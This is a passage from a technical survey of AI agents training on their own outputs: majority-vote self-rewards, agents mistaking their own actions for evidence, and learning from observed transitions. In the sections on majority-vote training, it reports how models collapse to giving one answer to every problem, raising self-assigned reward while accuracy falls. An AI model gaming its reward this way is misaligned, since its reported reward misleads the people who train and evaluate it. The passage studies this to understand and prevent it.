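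A threshold can do harm even when every label it lets through is correct. In the fare example, the true boundary is 8 and the starting boundary is 7.6. If the learner keeps only fares at least 1 away from the current boundary, it marks those from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 6.6 as refundable and those from 8.6 to 10 as non-refundable, all correctly. But the averages of the two groups are now 2.56 and 9.3, so the boundary moves to 5.93 and the error rises to 25% in a single round, faster than without a threshold. This happens because the threshold removed the fares between 6.6 and 8, which would have kept the boundary higher.

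Confidence can also rise without any learning. Oymak and Gulcu note that multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large number leaves its labels unchanged but drives the loss on those labels towards zero. Frei and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the weights after every step. Without such a limit, a network trained on its own labels may have high confidence simply because training rewarded it.

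### The majority answer as a label

When a language model solves maths problems, which have no fixed list of classes, self-training can use a vote in place of a confidence score. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards each attempt that matches the most common answer. If the model's correct answers agree with one another and its mistakes differ, the most common answer will often be right even when a single attempt usually isn't.

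In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model with seven billion parameters, on its own labels. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise. They trained it separately on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not seen in this training. With each collection, its peak accuracy was about double that of the original model. For two collections, MATH and a set of past problems from the American competition AIME, this peak roughly equalled the peak from training with correct answers. For DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, the model reached about 75% of the final performance of training with correct answers.

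On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward the model gave itself rose sharply. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Always giving the same answer maximizes the reward, because the model then always agrees with itself. The same collapse happened on MATH when training continued past two passes through the data.

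The simplest fix was to stop the labels from changing. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the results, and trained against those. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to the version that kept updating its labels, even though many of the stored labels must have been wrong. The supervised stage thus supplies a standard that later training cannot change. A model that gives one answer to everything no longer earns full reward, because it has to match thousands of different stored answers.

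They also found that a small set of problems with known answers, 1% of DAPO, was enough to tell when to stop training, but this again relies on correct answers from outside the model. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and allowed improvement over three passes through the data. The easy problems could be identified without correct answers, by selecting those on which the model gave the same answer most consistently.

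### Training on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the test questions themselves, without using their answers, in a method called test-time reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. It also rose on two other sets of maths problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one experiment with a smaller model, average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than that of the original model's majority vote, which had supplied the initial labels.

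Part of Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. On AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the true answer is 7, and out of 64 attempts, 10 give 5, 4 give 7 and the other 50 are scattered among other numbers. The most common answer, 5, becomes the label. The 50 scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct. That percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because all 10 attempts that training reinforces are wrong.

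Another part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split one set of problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so difficulty was not its main obstacle. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average response to them fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may have learned mainly to finish its answers in the expected form, a real improvement that it can make only once.

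*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with *TTRL*, analyses how training on the majority vote changes a model's answers to a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training ran to its optimum before the next vote, it would multiply the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, a p of 0.40 would rise to 0.64 after one round and 0.83 after two. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. If the majority answer never changes and every update raises p, the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, whether or not it is correct.

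Their experiments mostly fit this. They compared five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and performance rose and then fell with all five. Adjusting the training settings changed when the collapse came but rarely prevented it. But the size of the training set made a large difference. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. This may explain why training on test questions is usually safe, since a year's AIME has just 30 problems. Once a model agrees with itself on all 30, the reward provides no further training signal, and by then training has done little to push the model toward giving one answer to every problem.

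He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer to each was wrong, and it still got better at other problems. The formula can't explain this, because it treats each problem separately. They think training makes the model give its most common answer more often in general, which helps wherever that answer was already right. A rise in test scores is therefore poor evidence that the pseudo-labels were correct.

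### Which problems get worse

Average scores can hide large losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how three small open models did on individual problems during training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and became more consistent on them. They learned to solve only 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%. Comparing those last two figures is somewhat uneven, because a problem seems to count as degraded if accuracy drops, but as learned only if the model goes from failing to solving it. One Llama model with three billion parameters got worse at 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, even though its average score held steady or rose slightly.

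The damage happened early. On the problems that this Llama model eventually got wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at first, but almost never by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers: how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next. This rate rises while several answers compete and drops once one has won, before the test score visibly falls. Their method reduces the rewards while the vote is unstable, gives a small reward to strong minority answers, and skips many of the updates on problems where a once-contested vote has settled. It cut the share of degraded problems for the Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0%. Stronger models degraded less; Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8% of MATH-500, because it could already solve most of it.

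Adding more attempts to the vote does not solve the problem either. It makes the vote more likely to pick the answer the model favours, even when that answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability ρ on each attempt. The chance that a vote over m attempts fails to pick the model's more probable answer is at most e^(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²). With 301 attempts, the vote is wrong at most 0.24% of the time if ρ = 0.6, but right at most 0.24% of the time if ρ = 0.4.

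Wang and colleagues therefore try to reduce only the harm from unlucky votes, by making more cautious updates when a vote is close. Their method equalled or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 model-test combinations. Both it and the original test-time method collapsed on the 2025 AIME problems with two models that initially solved fewer than 1% of them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply as problems get harder, and uses an outside check to correct some of them.

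*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an especially clear collapse in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Under majority voting, the model came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1. The paper prevented the collapse by applying the reward only to the reasoning before the final answer, so that training did not directly reinforce the words of the answer itself. However, the reward still comes from the model's own vote.

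Wang and colleagues conclude that, without outside information, there is generally no way to tell whether a confident majority is right. If the booking agent reads "refundable as travel credit" as "refundable" nine times out of ten, asking it a thousand times will produce the same mistake by an overwhelming majority, and the agency would find out when a customer asked for a refund.

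## Mistaking its own actions for evidence

An agent's own actions can mislead it within a single session, even when its weights are frozen, because each action joins the history the agent uses to choose the next one. A wrong pseudo-label causes harm later, when someone trains a model on it.

Suppose that 30% of the agency's customers have to arrive before nine. The clerks learn which ones on the phone but don't record it. They buy the 7 a.m. flight for all of these customers and for 10% of the others. Early tickets therefore make up 37% of the recorded purchases, and 81% of the people who got one had to arrive before nine. A program trained on the records can get both figures right.

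The program then serves a customer on its own. It has no information from a phone call, so it buys the 7 a.m. flight with a probability of 37%, as often as the clerks did. If it buys that flight, its history then contains an early ticket. In the records, clerks usually booked a taxi after an early ticket because the customer was in a hurry, so the program books a taxi too. But the program chose the ticket at random, so the chance that this customer has a nine o'clock deadline is still 30%.

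Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this an auto-suggestive delusion. The program treats its own action as evidence of the hidden fact that guided the expert's actions. It may predict the clerks' sessions as well as anyone could, and it goes wrong only when it acts in their place, so more records of the same kind won't help.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records list the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Every recorded session is therefore either box 1 with a prize or box 2 with a prize.

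A model trained on these records predicts well when it only watches the expert. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right.

Now the model has to choose. It samples from its prediction of what the expert would do, and box 1 comes up. If it updates on this as it would on the expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is in box 1 as

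(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

If box 2 had come up, the model would have assigned it the same certainty, but it will find a frog only half the time.

The mistake is in the 1 and the 0. They are the probabilities that an informed expert opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. The model's draw had the same probability, 1/2, wherever the prize was. With the right numbers, the calculation becomes

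(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The first calculation conditions on the action, treating it as an ordinary observation. The second treats it as an intervention, usually written do(a). An intervention is a variable that the agent sets itself, so its value is not evidence about the causes that would normally produce it.

The second calculation requires knowing what causes what. Suppose somebody waits for the agent to pick a box and then puts the prize in it. Picking box 1 then determines where the prize is, so a probability of 1 is correct. The expert's records would look the same in both versions, so no amount of data on boxes and prizes can show which calculation to use.

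### The factor that drops out

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the agent's action and o what the agent observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that one still has to divide by the total over all values of θ, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The second formula omits the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. The action still appears in P(o | θ, a), because the meaning of finding a frog depends on whether the agent opened box 1 or box 2.

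Ortega and colleagues conclude that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". If the agent opens box 1 and finds a frog, the intervening formula correctly gives probability 1 that the prize is in box 2. The conditioning formula gives 0/0, because the agent had already ruled out the only arrangement with a frog in box 1.

The idea goes back to *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008; journal version 2010), which describes a statistician who observes one value of a series, fits a model to it and simulates a second value. She would never add the simulated value to her data, because it only reflects what her model already contained. But suppose the source then produces a third value that depends on the simulated one. She needs the second value to interpret the third, but she still can't count the second as a measurement.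 She therefore keeps the probability of the third value given the second and drops the probability of the second.

Ortega and Braun turned this into a method for building agents, the Bayesian control rule. The designer starts with a set of experts, each suited to one possible environment. The agent gives each expert a weight and changes the weights only when the environment responds. At every step it draws one expert at random, in proportion to the weights, and does what that expert would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose an imitator that also leaves its own actions out of its evidence.

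The agent's behaviour converges to the right expert's under certain conditions, but not in general. One is that the evidence against each wrong environment doesn't vary too widely from run to run. Another difficulty is that two environments may differ only in places that one expert never visits, so an agent that follows that expert gets no evidence to tell them apart. It has to follow a different expert for long enough to reach those places, and it doesn't know in advance how long that is.

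### Locking on to a wrong arm

In the prize-or-frog problem, opening the box exposes the mistake, but over many steps the agent's own choices can outweigh what it observes. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a five-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The agent's model contains all these probabilities but not which arm is best. In each round, the agent chooses an arm by sampling from its prediction of the expert's choice.

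Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so conditioning on the choice multiplies the odds of arm 3, against any other given arm, by 6. The missing payout divides those odds by 3, so overall they double, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%. An agent that treats the pull as an intervention lowers the probability from 20% to 8%. After five failures in a row on arm 3, the first agent puts the probability at 89% and the second at 0.1%.

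Playing longer doesn't solve this. Suppose arm 1 is the best but the agent is almost sure that arm 3 is. It will pull arm 3 in about 60% of rounds. On average, its own choices add 0.90 per round to the natural log of the odds of arm 3 over arm 1, while the payouts subtract only 0.38, so its confidence in the wrong arm tends to grow. If the agent doesn't count its choices as evidence, the payouts gradually correct it.

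Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, one run settled on the best arm, another pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times, and the third mostly pulled arm 2. With intervening, all three runs tried several arms and mainly pulled the best one by the end. The arithmetic is better evidence than these runs, because three is a very small sample and some runs repeat an arm more often than the stated probabilities suggest, since no arm should have more than a 60% chance of being pulled in any round.

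The intervening agent uses Thompson sampling, a standard method in which it draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Reinforcement learning researchers rarely encounter the delusion because their equations treat an action as an input that selects a probability distribution, and don't assign the action itself a probability. A sequence model does assign actions a probability, because it predicts both actions and observations as the next symbol.

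### Teaching with an expert on call

A neural network has no separate factor for P(a | θ), so a programmer can't delete it. Ortega and colleagues get the same result by changing how they train the network. In each training session, the developers draw a hidden fact at random and reveal it to the expert but not to the agent. At each step, the agent predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction, and this action goes into the history. The expert then tells the developers what the right action would have been at that step. The agent's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. This is counterfactual teaching, because nobody carries out the expert's action.

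The agent also has to predict how the environment responds to its actions, and it receives the same kind of penalty for this prediction. This teaches it facts, because the response really happened.

The method works because the agent can't see the hidden fact during training, so its actions in training contain no information about that fact. When it opens box 1 in a training session, it finds a frog half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2. Developers can freeze the weights after training, and the agent will still adapt to what it observes within a session.

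DAgger requires the same of the expert, but to correct distribution shift. Its advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. But using a larger model or training it on more sessions doesn't remove the delusion, because errors in predicting expert sessions don't cause it.

Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. Suppose the clerk in a recorded session bought the 10 a.m. flight, but the agent samples the 7 a.m. flight. The developers can penalize the agent for the difference, but they can't continue the session, because the record doesn't show what would have happened if this customer had got the 7 a.m. ticket. Switching to another record that starts with the 7 a.m. flight brings back the false link between ticket and deadline, because clerks usually bought that flight for customers with a deadline. Adding recordings doesn't help, however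 many there are, because box 1 contains the prize in every prize-or-frog record.

Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021 and argued that any solution needs assumptions about what the expert might have known. The agency could probably avoid much of the trouble by having its clerks write down why they bought each ticket. Developers could then use the records to estimate every term of the intervening formula.

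Learning is harder still for language models because the same word can come from the user or the model, and it should count as evidence only when it comes from the user. A history of three binary symbols can take 8 forms, but if each symbol could have been either observed or produced by the model, there are 64 forms to learn.

### When conditioning is harmless

If the customer says in her first message that she must arrive before nine, the clerk's phone call no longer matters, because the agent already knows the hidden fact and the extra factor cannot change its belief. The extra factor also has little effect when her messages make the fact nearly certain. Under the clerks' habits, conditioning on an early ticket multiplies the odds of a deadline by 10, which raises a probability of 30% to 81% but a probability of 99% only to 99.9%. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect little harm in many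 practical domains, provided that observations are informative enough.

The delusion also doesn't arise if there are no hidden facts. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states that, for a program that predicts the consequences of actions, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction if the program takes the full state into account and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. A world model can then learn the effects of actions from ordinary logs of observed results, provided that the logs cover the relevant situations and actions. A chess program has access to the full state because the whole position is on the board, but a travel agency's logs lack what customers tell its clerks on the phone.

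### Expecting its own later moves to be poor

The hidden fact may also be who is acting. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained on the records of many people, most of them not very good. To get good actions from such a model, developers label each session with its result, train on the labelled sessions, and then ask for actions typical of a session labelled a success. Even a perfect predictor can choose bad actions when used this way.

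Their example is a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, so picking them is the best plan. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose the recorded players pick at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to pick two more, so 1/8 of all players win that way. Another 1/4 win after starting with a heart. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so a model that acts like a winner starts with a diamond a third of the time.

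Once it has picked a diamond, the model plays perfectly, since every winner who started that way picked two more. But it wins only two games in three, when it could win them all, because it picks the first card as if a random player would pick the others. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. This incoherence makes an agent too cautious about any plan that needs several good moves in a row.

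They argue that further training on the model's own play removes the problem. The developers let the model play and train it on the games it wins. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an action is its old probability times the chance of winning after it, divided by the overall chance of winning. The model now always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each round of training doubles the odds of a diamond. The probability of starting with a diamond goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1.

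Douglas and colleagues prove that this happens whenever there are finitely many states, actions and steps, each game ends in a win or a loss, and the starting policy gives every action some chance. The policy then converges to an optimal one. They measure incoherence by adding up, over all states, the difference between the policy and the same policy conditioned on winning. This total falls to zero. The proof assumes that each round of training reproduces the winning games exactly, which would take unlimited games and a perfect learner.

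It also assumes that the agent sees the full state. If something hidden affects the result, asking for success can itself cause a delusion, as Ortega and colleagues point out. For example, an agency might ask its model for actions typical of sessions rated five stars. Many of the customers in those sessions were easy to please, so the model will act as though the current customer is too.

### Why retraining can work

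Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions, while Douglas and colleagues find that retraining a model on its own behaviour removes them. Both can be right, because the records in the second case include what the environment did. The next version of the agency's program learns nothing about deadlines if the agency files the program's early tickets as though clerks had bought them. But if the agency also records which of these customers turned out to have a deadline, the records will show that about 30% did, which weakens the false link between early tickets and deadlines.

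Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The first ten digits of its code were the same in every game and the last five varied. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had set the last switches. A small model trained on these games also predicted that the lock would open after it had set the last switches, although it had only guessed their settings. The experimenters then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures labeled as failures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions of success and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

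The model opened 17.1% of locks after the extra training, barely more than the 16.3% it opened before. The training corrected the model's forecasts but couldn't teach it the five digits, which changed every time. The demonstrations were still useful, since a model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of locks.

The experiment on incoherence used noughts and crosses. The model first learned from all 255,168 possible games and then from its own games against a random opponent. When asked to win, it raised its average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83 over two rounds of retraining, counting a draw as half a win. But the measure of incoherence fell after the first round and rose again after the second. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but it leaves open whether the model improved because it became more coherent or just because it had trained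 on more games.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep these faults, because a model that misjudges what its actions can achieve may be less able to carry out a dangerous plan. This safeguard seems fragile if ordinary further training removes the faults.

### Tests in language models

Douglas and colleagues worked with small models and simple games, leaving full-scale language models to later work, but they describe how the delusion might appear in those larger models. A model that can't identify a paper's author guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and writers who name an author usually know who it is, so the model goes on to write confidently about Maxwell's paper.

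A model's random choice can look like a report of an earlier one. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers a guessing game in which a model is told to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number. If the model always picks its most probable word until that question and samples at random only for the answer, every repetition of the game is identical up to the answer, but the answers can differ. A reply of "7" therefore doesn't report an earlier choice, and any reason the model then gives for having chosen 7 is a post hoc explanation.

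Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether a model counts its own answer as evidence, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. With no other information added, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the model was overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never changed its mind.

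Simple copying doesn't explain this bias. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, the model abandoned it 74.5% of the time. The bias also doesn't fit neatly with the theory of Ortega and colleagues, because it disappeared when the experimenters attributed the first answer to another model. A model that confused its own outputs with outside evidence should have given the other model's answer at least as much weight. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for consistency with the model's own earlier answers. The bias also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so strictly speaking no fact was hidden. But information that a model fails to use may have the same effect as hidden information.

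Agents that use tools sometimes repeat a call that has already failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When a record of a failed tool call appeared in the text, the probability of choosing that call again from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the effect of having written the call from the effect of learning that it failed. Having written the call accounted for 83% of the harm.

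This division resembles the one between P(a | θ) and P(o | θ, a), but either copying or a mistaken inference could explain the first part. Copying seems the better explanation here. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the call.

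A larger model responded more sensibly to results. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, issued a given action 73.7% of the time before it had ever run it. A note saying that the model had proposed the action but not run it made almost no difference (73.9%). The figure fell to 29.0% when the note also gave the result, and to 16.5% with a record of the model running the action. These figures measure repetition, not belief, so they can't rule out a delusion about some hidden fact. All the models in these tests are also small or more than a year old, and the size of the effects may be different in the strongest current models.

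A model's past mistakes can also act as evidence about who is writing. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a self-conditioning effect, in which a model that sees its own errors in the text makes more of them. We would expect this from a predictor continuing an error-prone author's work, although other explanations are possible. Asking the model to check its work did not fully remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in view helped Gemma 3 12B considerably, but the task did not depend on anything earlier. A booking agent that dropped its early turns would also lose the message about the meeting in Lisbon.

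## Learning from the observed results of its own actions

An agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, such as an airline's reply to a booking request. Because the airline's system supplies the reply to the agent's request, observed transitions like this one are the most trustworthy training data an agent can produce for itself.

The observed results of an agent's actions are trustworthy even when the agent acts badly. For example, a travel agency's agent might book a forty-minute connection that makes a customer miss her second flight. If the agency uses this booking as a demonstration, the next version will learn to book connections that are too short. The agency can instead record the booking and its result as a transition, which gives the next version a correct example of what a forty-minute connection can lead to.

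Training on transitions maximizes the sum of log p(s′ | s, a) over the records. For a given situation and action, the best-fitting p for each result is the share of records with that result. If seven out of ten forty-minute connections failed, the model should predict failure with a probability of 70%. This holds whether the agent chose those connections for good reasons or at random, provided that nothing hidden influenced both the choice and the result. The agent's choices determine only how many records there are. With n records, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which in this example is about 14 percentage points for ten records and under 2 for a thousand.

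But an agent that correctly predicts the results of its actions can still choose the wrong action. For example, it may predict which error message will appear if it enters a past date, and still enter a date the customer doesn't want. Every method below therefore needs some way to turn better predictions into better actions.

### Early experience

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reuses the expert's sessions to help an agent learn from the results of its own actions. Its example is an agent learning to book flights on the web. In ordinary imitation, the agent sees only successful bookings, so it never learns how the website responds to a badly completed form.

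They start with N expert examples, each a situation sᵢ and the expert's action aᵢ. In each situation, the untrained agent proposes K other actions. The experimenters carry out each one from that same situation and record the next state, sᵢʲ. They then train the model to predict these states by minimizing

−Σ log p(sᵢʲ | sᵢ, aᵢʲ),

where the sum runs over all the alternatives, and they add the expert's own transitions. States in these environments are text, such as a web page or an error message, so a language model can predict them word by word without a separate world model. Finally, they train the same weights on the expert's actions, as in plain imitation. They call the method implicit world modelling. The total number of training updates is the same as for imitation alone, so longer training can't explain a gain.

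In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the 21,031 expert actions and eight random alternatives to each, drawn from the list of allowed actions, gave 189,279 transitions. Many of the results are uneventful. For example, examining a desk again usually produces "Nothing happens", but an agent that has learned this can stop doing it.

A second method, self-reflection, also uses this kind of data. The model sees the expert's action, a few alternatives and the result of each, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It is then trained to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. In one example, a shopper has a budget of $20, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the alternative is a $30 red one. The model explains that the red shirt is over budget, a lesson that also applies to other purchases.

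Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on eight benchmarks. Both methods beat imitation in all 24 combinations, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the success rates in percent were as follows:

| Benchmark | Imitation | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld after reinforcement learning | 93.8 | 97.7 | 98.5 |
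| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebShop after reinforcement learning | 80.5 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |

Self-reflection helped most with tasks that have many constraints, such as planning a trip. Both methods kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for completing the task. Reinforcement learning without a supervised stage reached 83.6% on ALFWorld but only 0.8% on WebShop, presumably because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from.

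Some individual differences are small. The ALFWorld percentages suggest a test of 128 tasks, so the rise from 80.5% to 85.9% would mean seven more tasks completed. The consistency across models and benchmarks is better evidence than any single result. On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, the same model improved from 63.3% to 78.1% with implicit world modelling, so the alternatives seem to prepare an agent for some of the situations that expert sessions leave out.

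The methods also need fewer demonstrations. With an eighth of the 1,571 WebShop sessions, they did better than imitation with all of them. On ALFWorld, half the sessions were enough to do so. More alternatives per situation generally improved implicit world modelling, while self-reflection worked best with two to four. With many alternatives, some are likely to be as good as the expert's action, and the model has to explain why the expert's action is better when it isn't. The same problem would occur wherever the expert was wrong, because the prompt asks the model to justify the expert's choice.

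Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations that the model wrote without seeing any results. Training on these lowered the success rate from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld. In self-reflection, the model also writes the explanations itself, but it can draw on observed results.

### Smaller gains in later tests

The results in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* come from the group that invented the method. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), from a different group, repeated the comparison on two benchmarks and reported less favourable results. On ALFWorld, with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three original models, imitation reached 82.5%, implicit world modelling 83.1% and self-reflection 83.3%. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks, the figures with Qwen3-8B were 43.7%, 43.3% and 45.0%. These differences are smaller than the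 variation between runs. The results were probably less favourable partly because the imitation baseline was stronger. It reached 84.9% on the familiar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.1% in the original experiment.

The same paper shows how important it is to return to expert data afterwards. Training only on next states reduced the model's success rate on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%, apparently because practice at writing the environment's replies made it worse at choosing actions. Subsequent reinforcement learning raised the rate to 80.4%, about the same as reinforcement learning alone (81.0%). *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replicated this sequence and reached 60.8%, far below the roughly 78% from reinforcement learning alone.

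Changing how training scores predictions made a large difference. The usual loss penalizes any departure from the exact wording of the next state. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* instead rewards the model when its prediction is close enough in meaning to what happened, as measured by a separate model that compares texts. This raised success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6% with no demonstrations and no reward for completing tasks, and to 87.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues found that an agent trained this way later explored a wider range of states and actions. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains an agent to act and to predict at the same time, using the next observations that reinforcement learning already produces, and reports consistent improvements with very little overhead.

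Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, tried implicit world modelling with only 32 demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, it lowered a small Qwen model's success rate on ALFWorld from 12.0% to 3.1%. After reinforcement learning, the model did slightly better with it than without it, at 76.8% compared with 74.0%. So an eighth of WebShop's sessions may be enough for a model to turn predictions into actions, but a few dozen probably are not, at least for a model this small.

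Cai and colleagues think that the next observation is often the wrong thing to predict, because it may not contain what the agent needs for its decision. For example, after selecting a fare, the agent sees a page with a price, but it needs to know whether it can still add a bag later. In their method, the agent lists what it believes about the environment and what it doesn't know. A search finds relevant transitions from other sessions, and a language model uses them to write an answer, which becomes the training target. This raised the final ALFWorld score to 83.1%, but the answers are less trustworthy than the transitions themselves. When three other models checked a sample, they judged by majority vote that the transitions supported only 80% of the answers.

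### Learning without a demonstrator

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, used no expert sessions. They studied small models in games such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16.3% to 25.6%. But the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed fell from 47.3% to 34.0%, as the model got better at one way of playing and lost others.

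To address this, the experimenters fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. The model first plays by itself, and before each move it writes down the current state and its prediction of the next one. The experimenters then replace both descriptions with the true states from the game, leave the model's plans and moves unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the result. After reinforcement learning, this model solved 59.8% of the puzzles.

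Much of that gain came from also adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the description of the board. With reinforcement learning, this change alone reached 52.7%. Training on transitions contributed much more in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. There, coordinates alone reached 27.6%, and the full method reached 70.9%.

In one variant, Chen and colleagues tested whether the environment has to supply the answer by leaving the model's own descriptions of the states uncorrected in the training data. Success in Sokoban was 39.2%, lower than the 52.7% without any such training. The format, the game and the moves were the same, so the difference must come from whether the state descriptions were true.

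Data from random moves also did much worse, at 20.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a fairly capable policy has to collect the data. The result may also be due to their training loss, which covers the moves as well as the states, so a model trained on random play is also trained to play at random. An accurate transition can contain a bad action, so a method that trains on both states and actions has to be careful about the actions.

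What the model learned was also specific to the game. After training on Sokoban, it solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles, compared with 17.2% before any training. The method needs access to the true state, which a simulator can provide but an airline's website usually can't. All the figures come from single training runs.

### Storing a correction when a prediction fails

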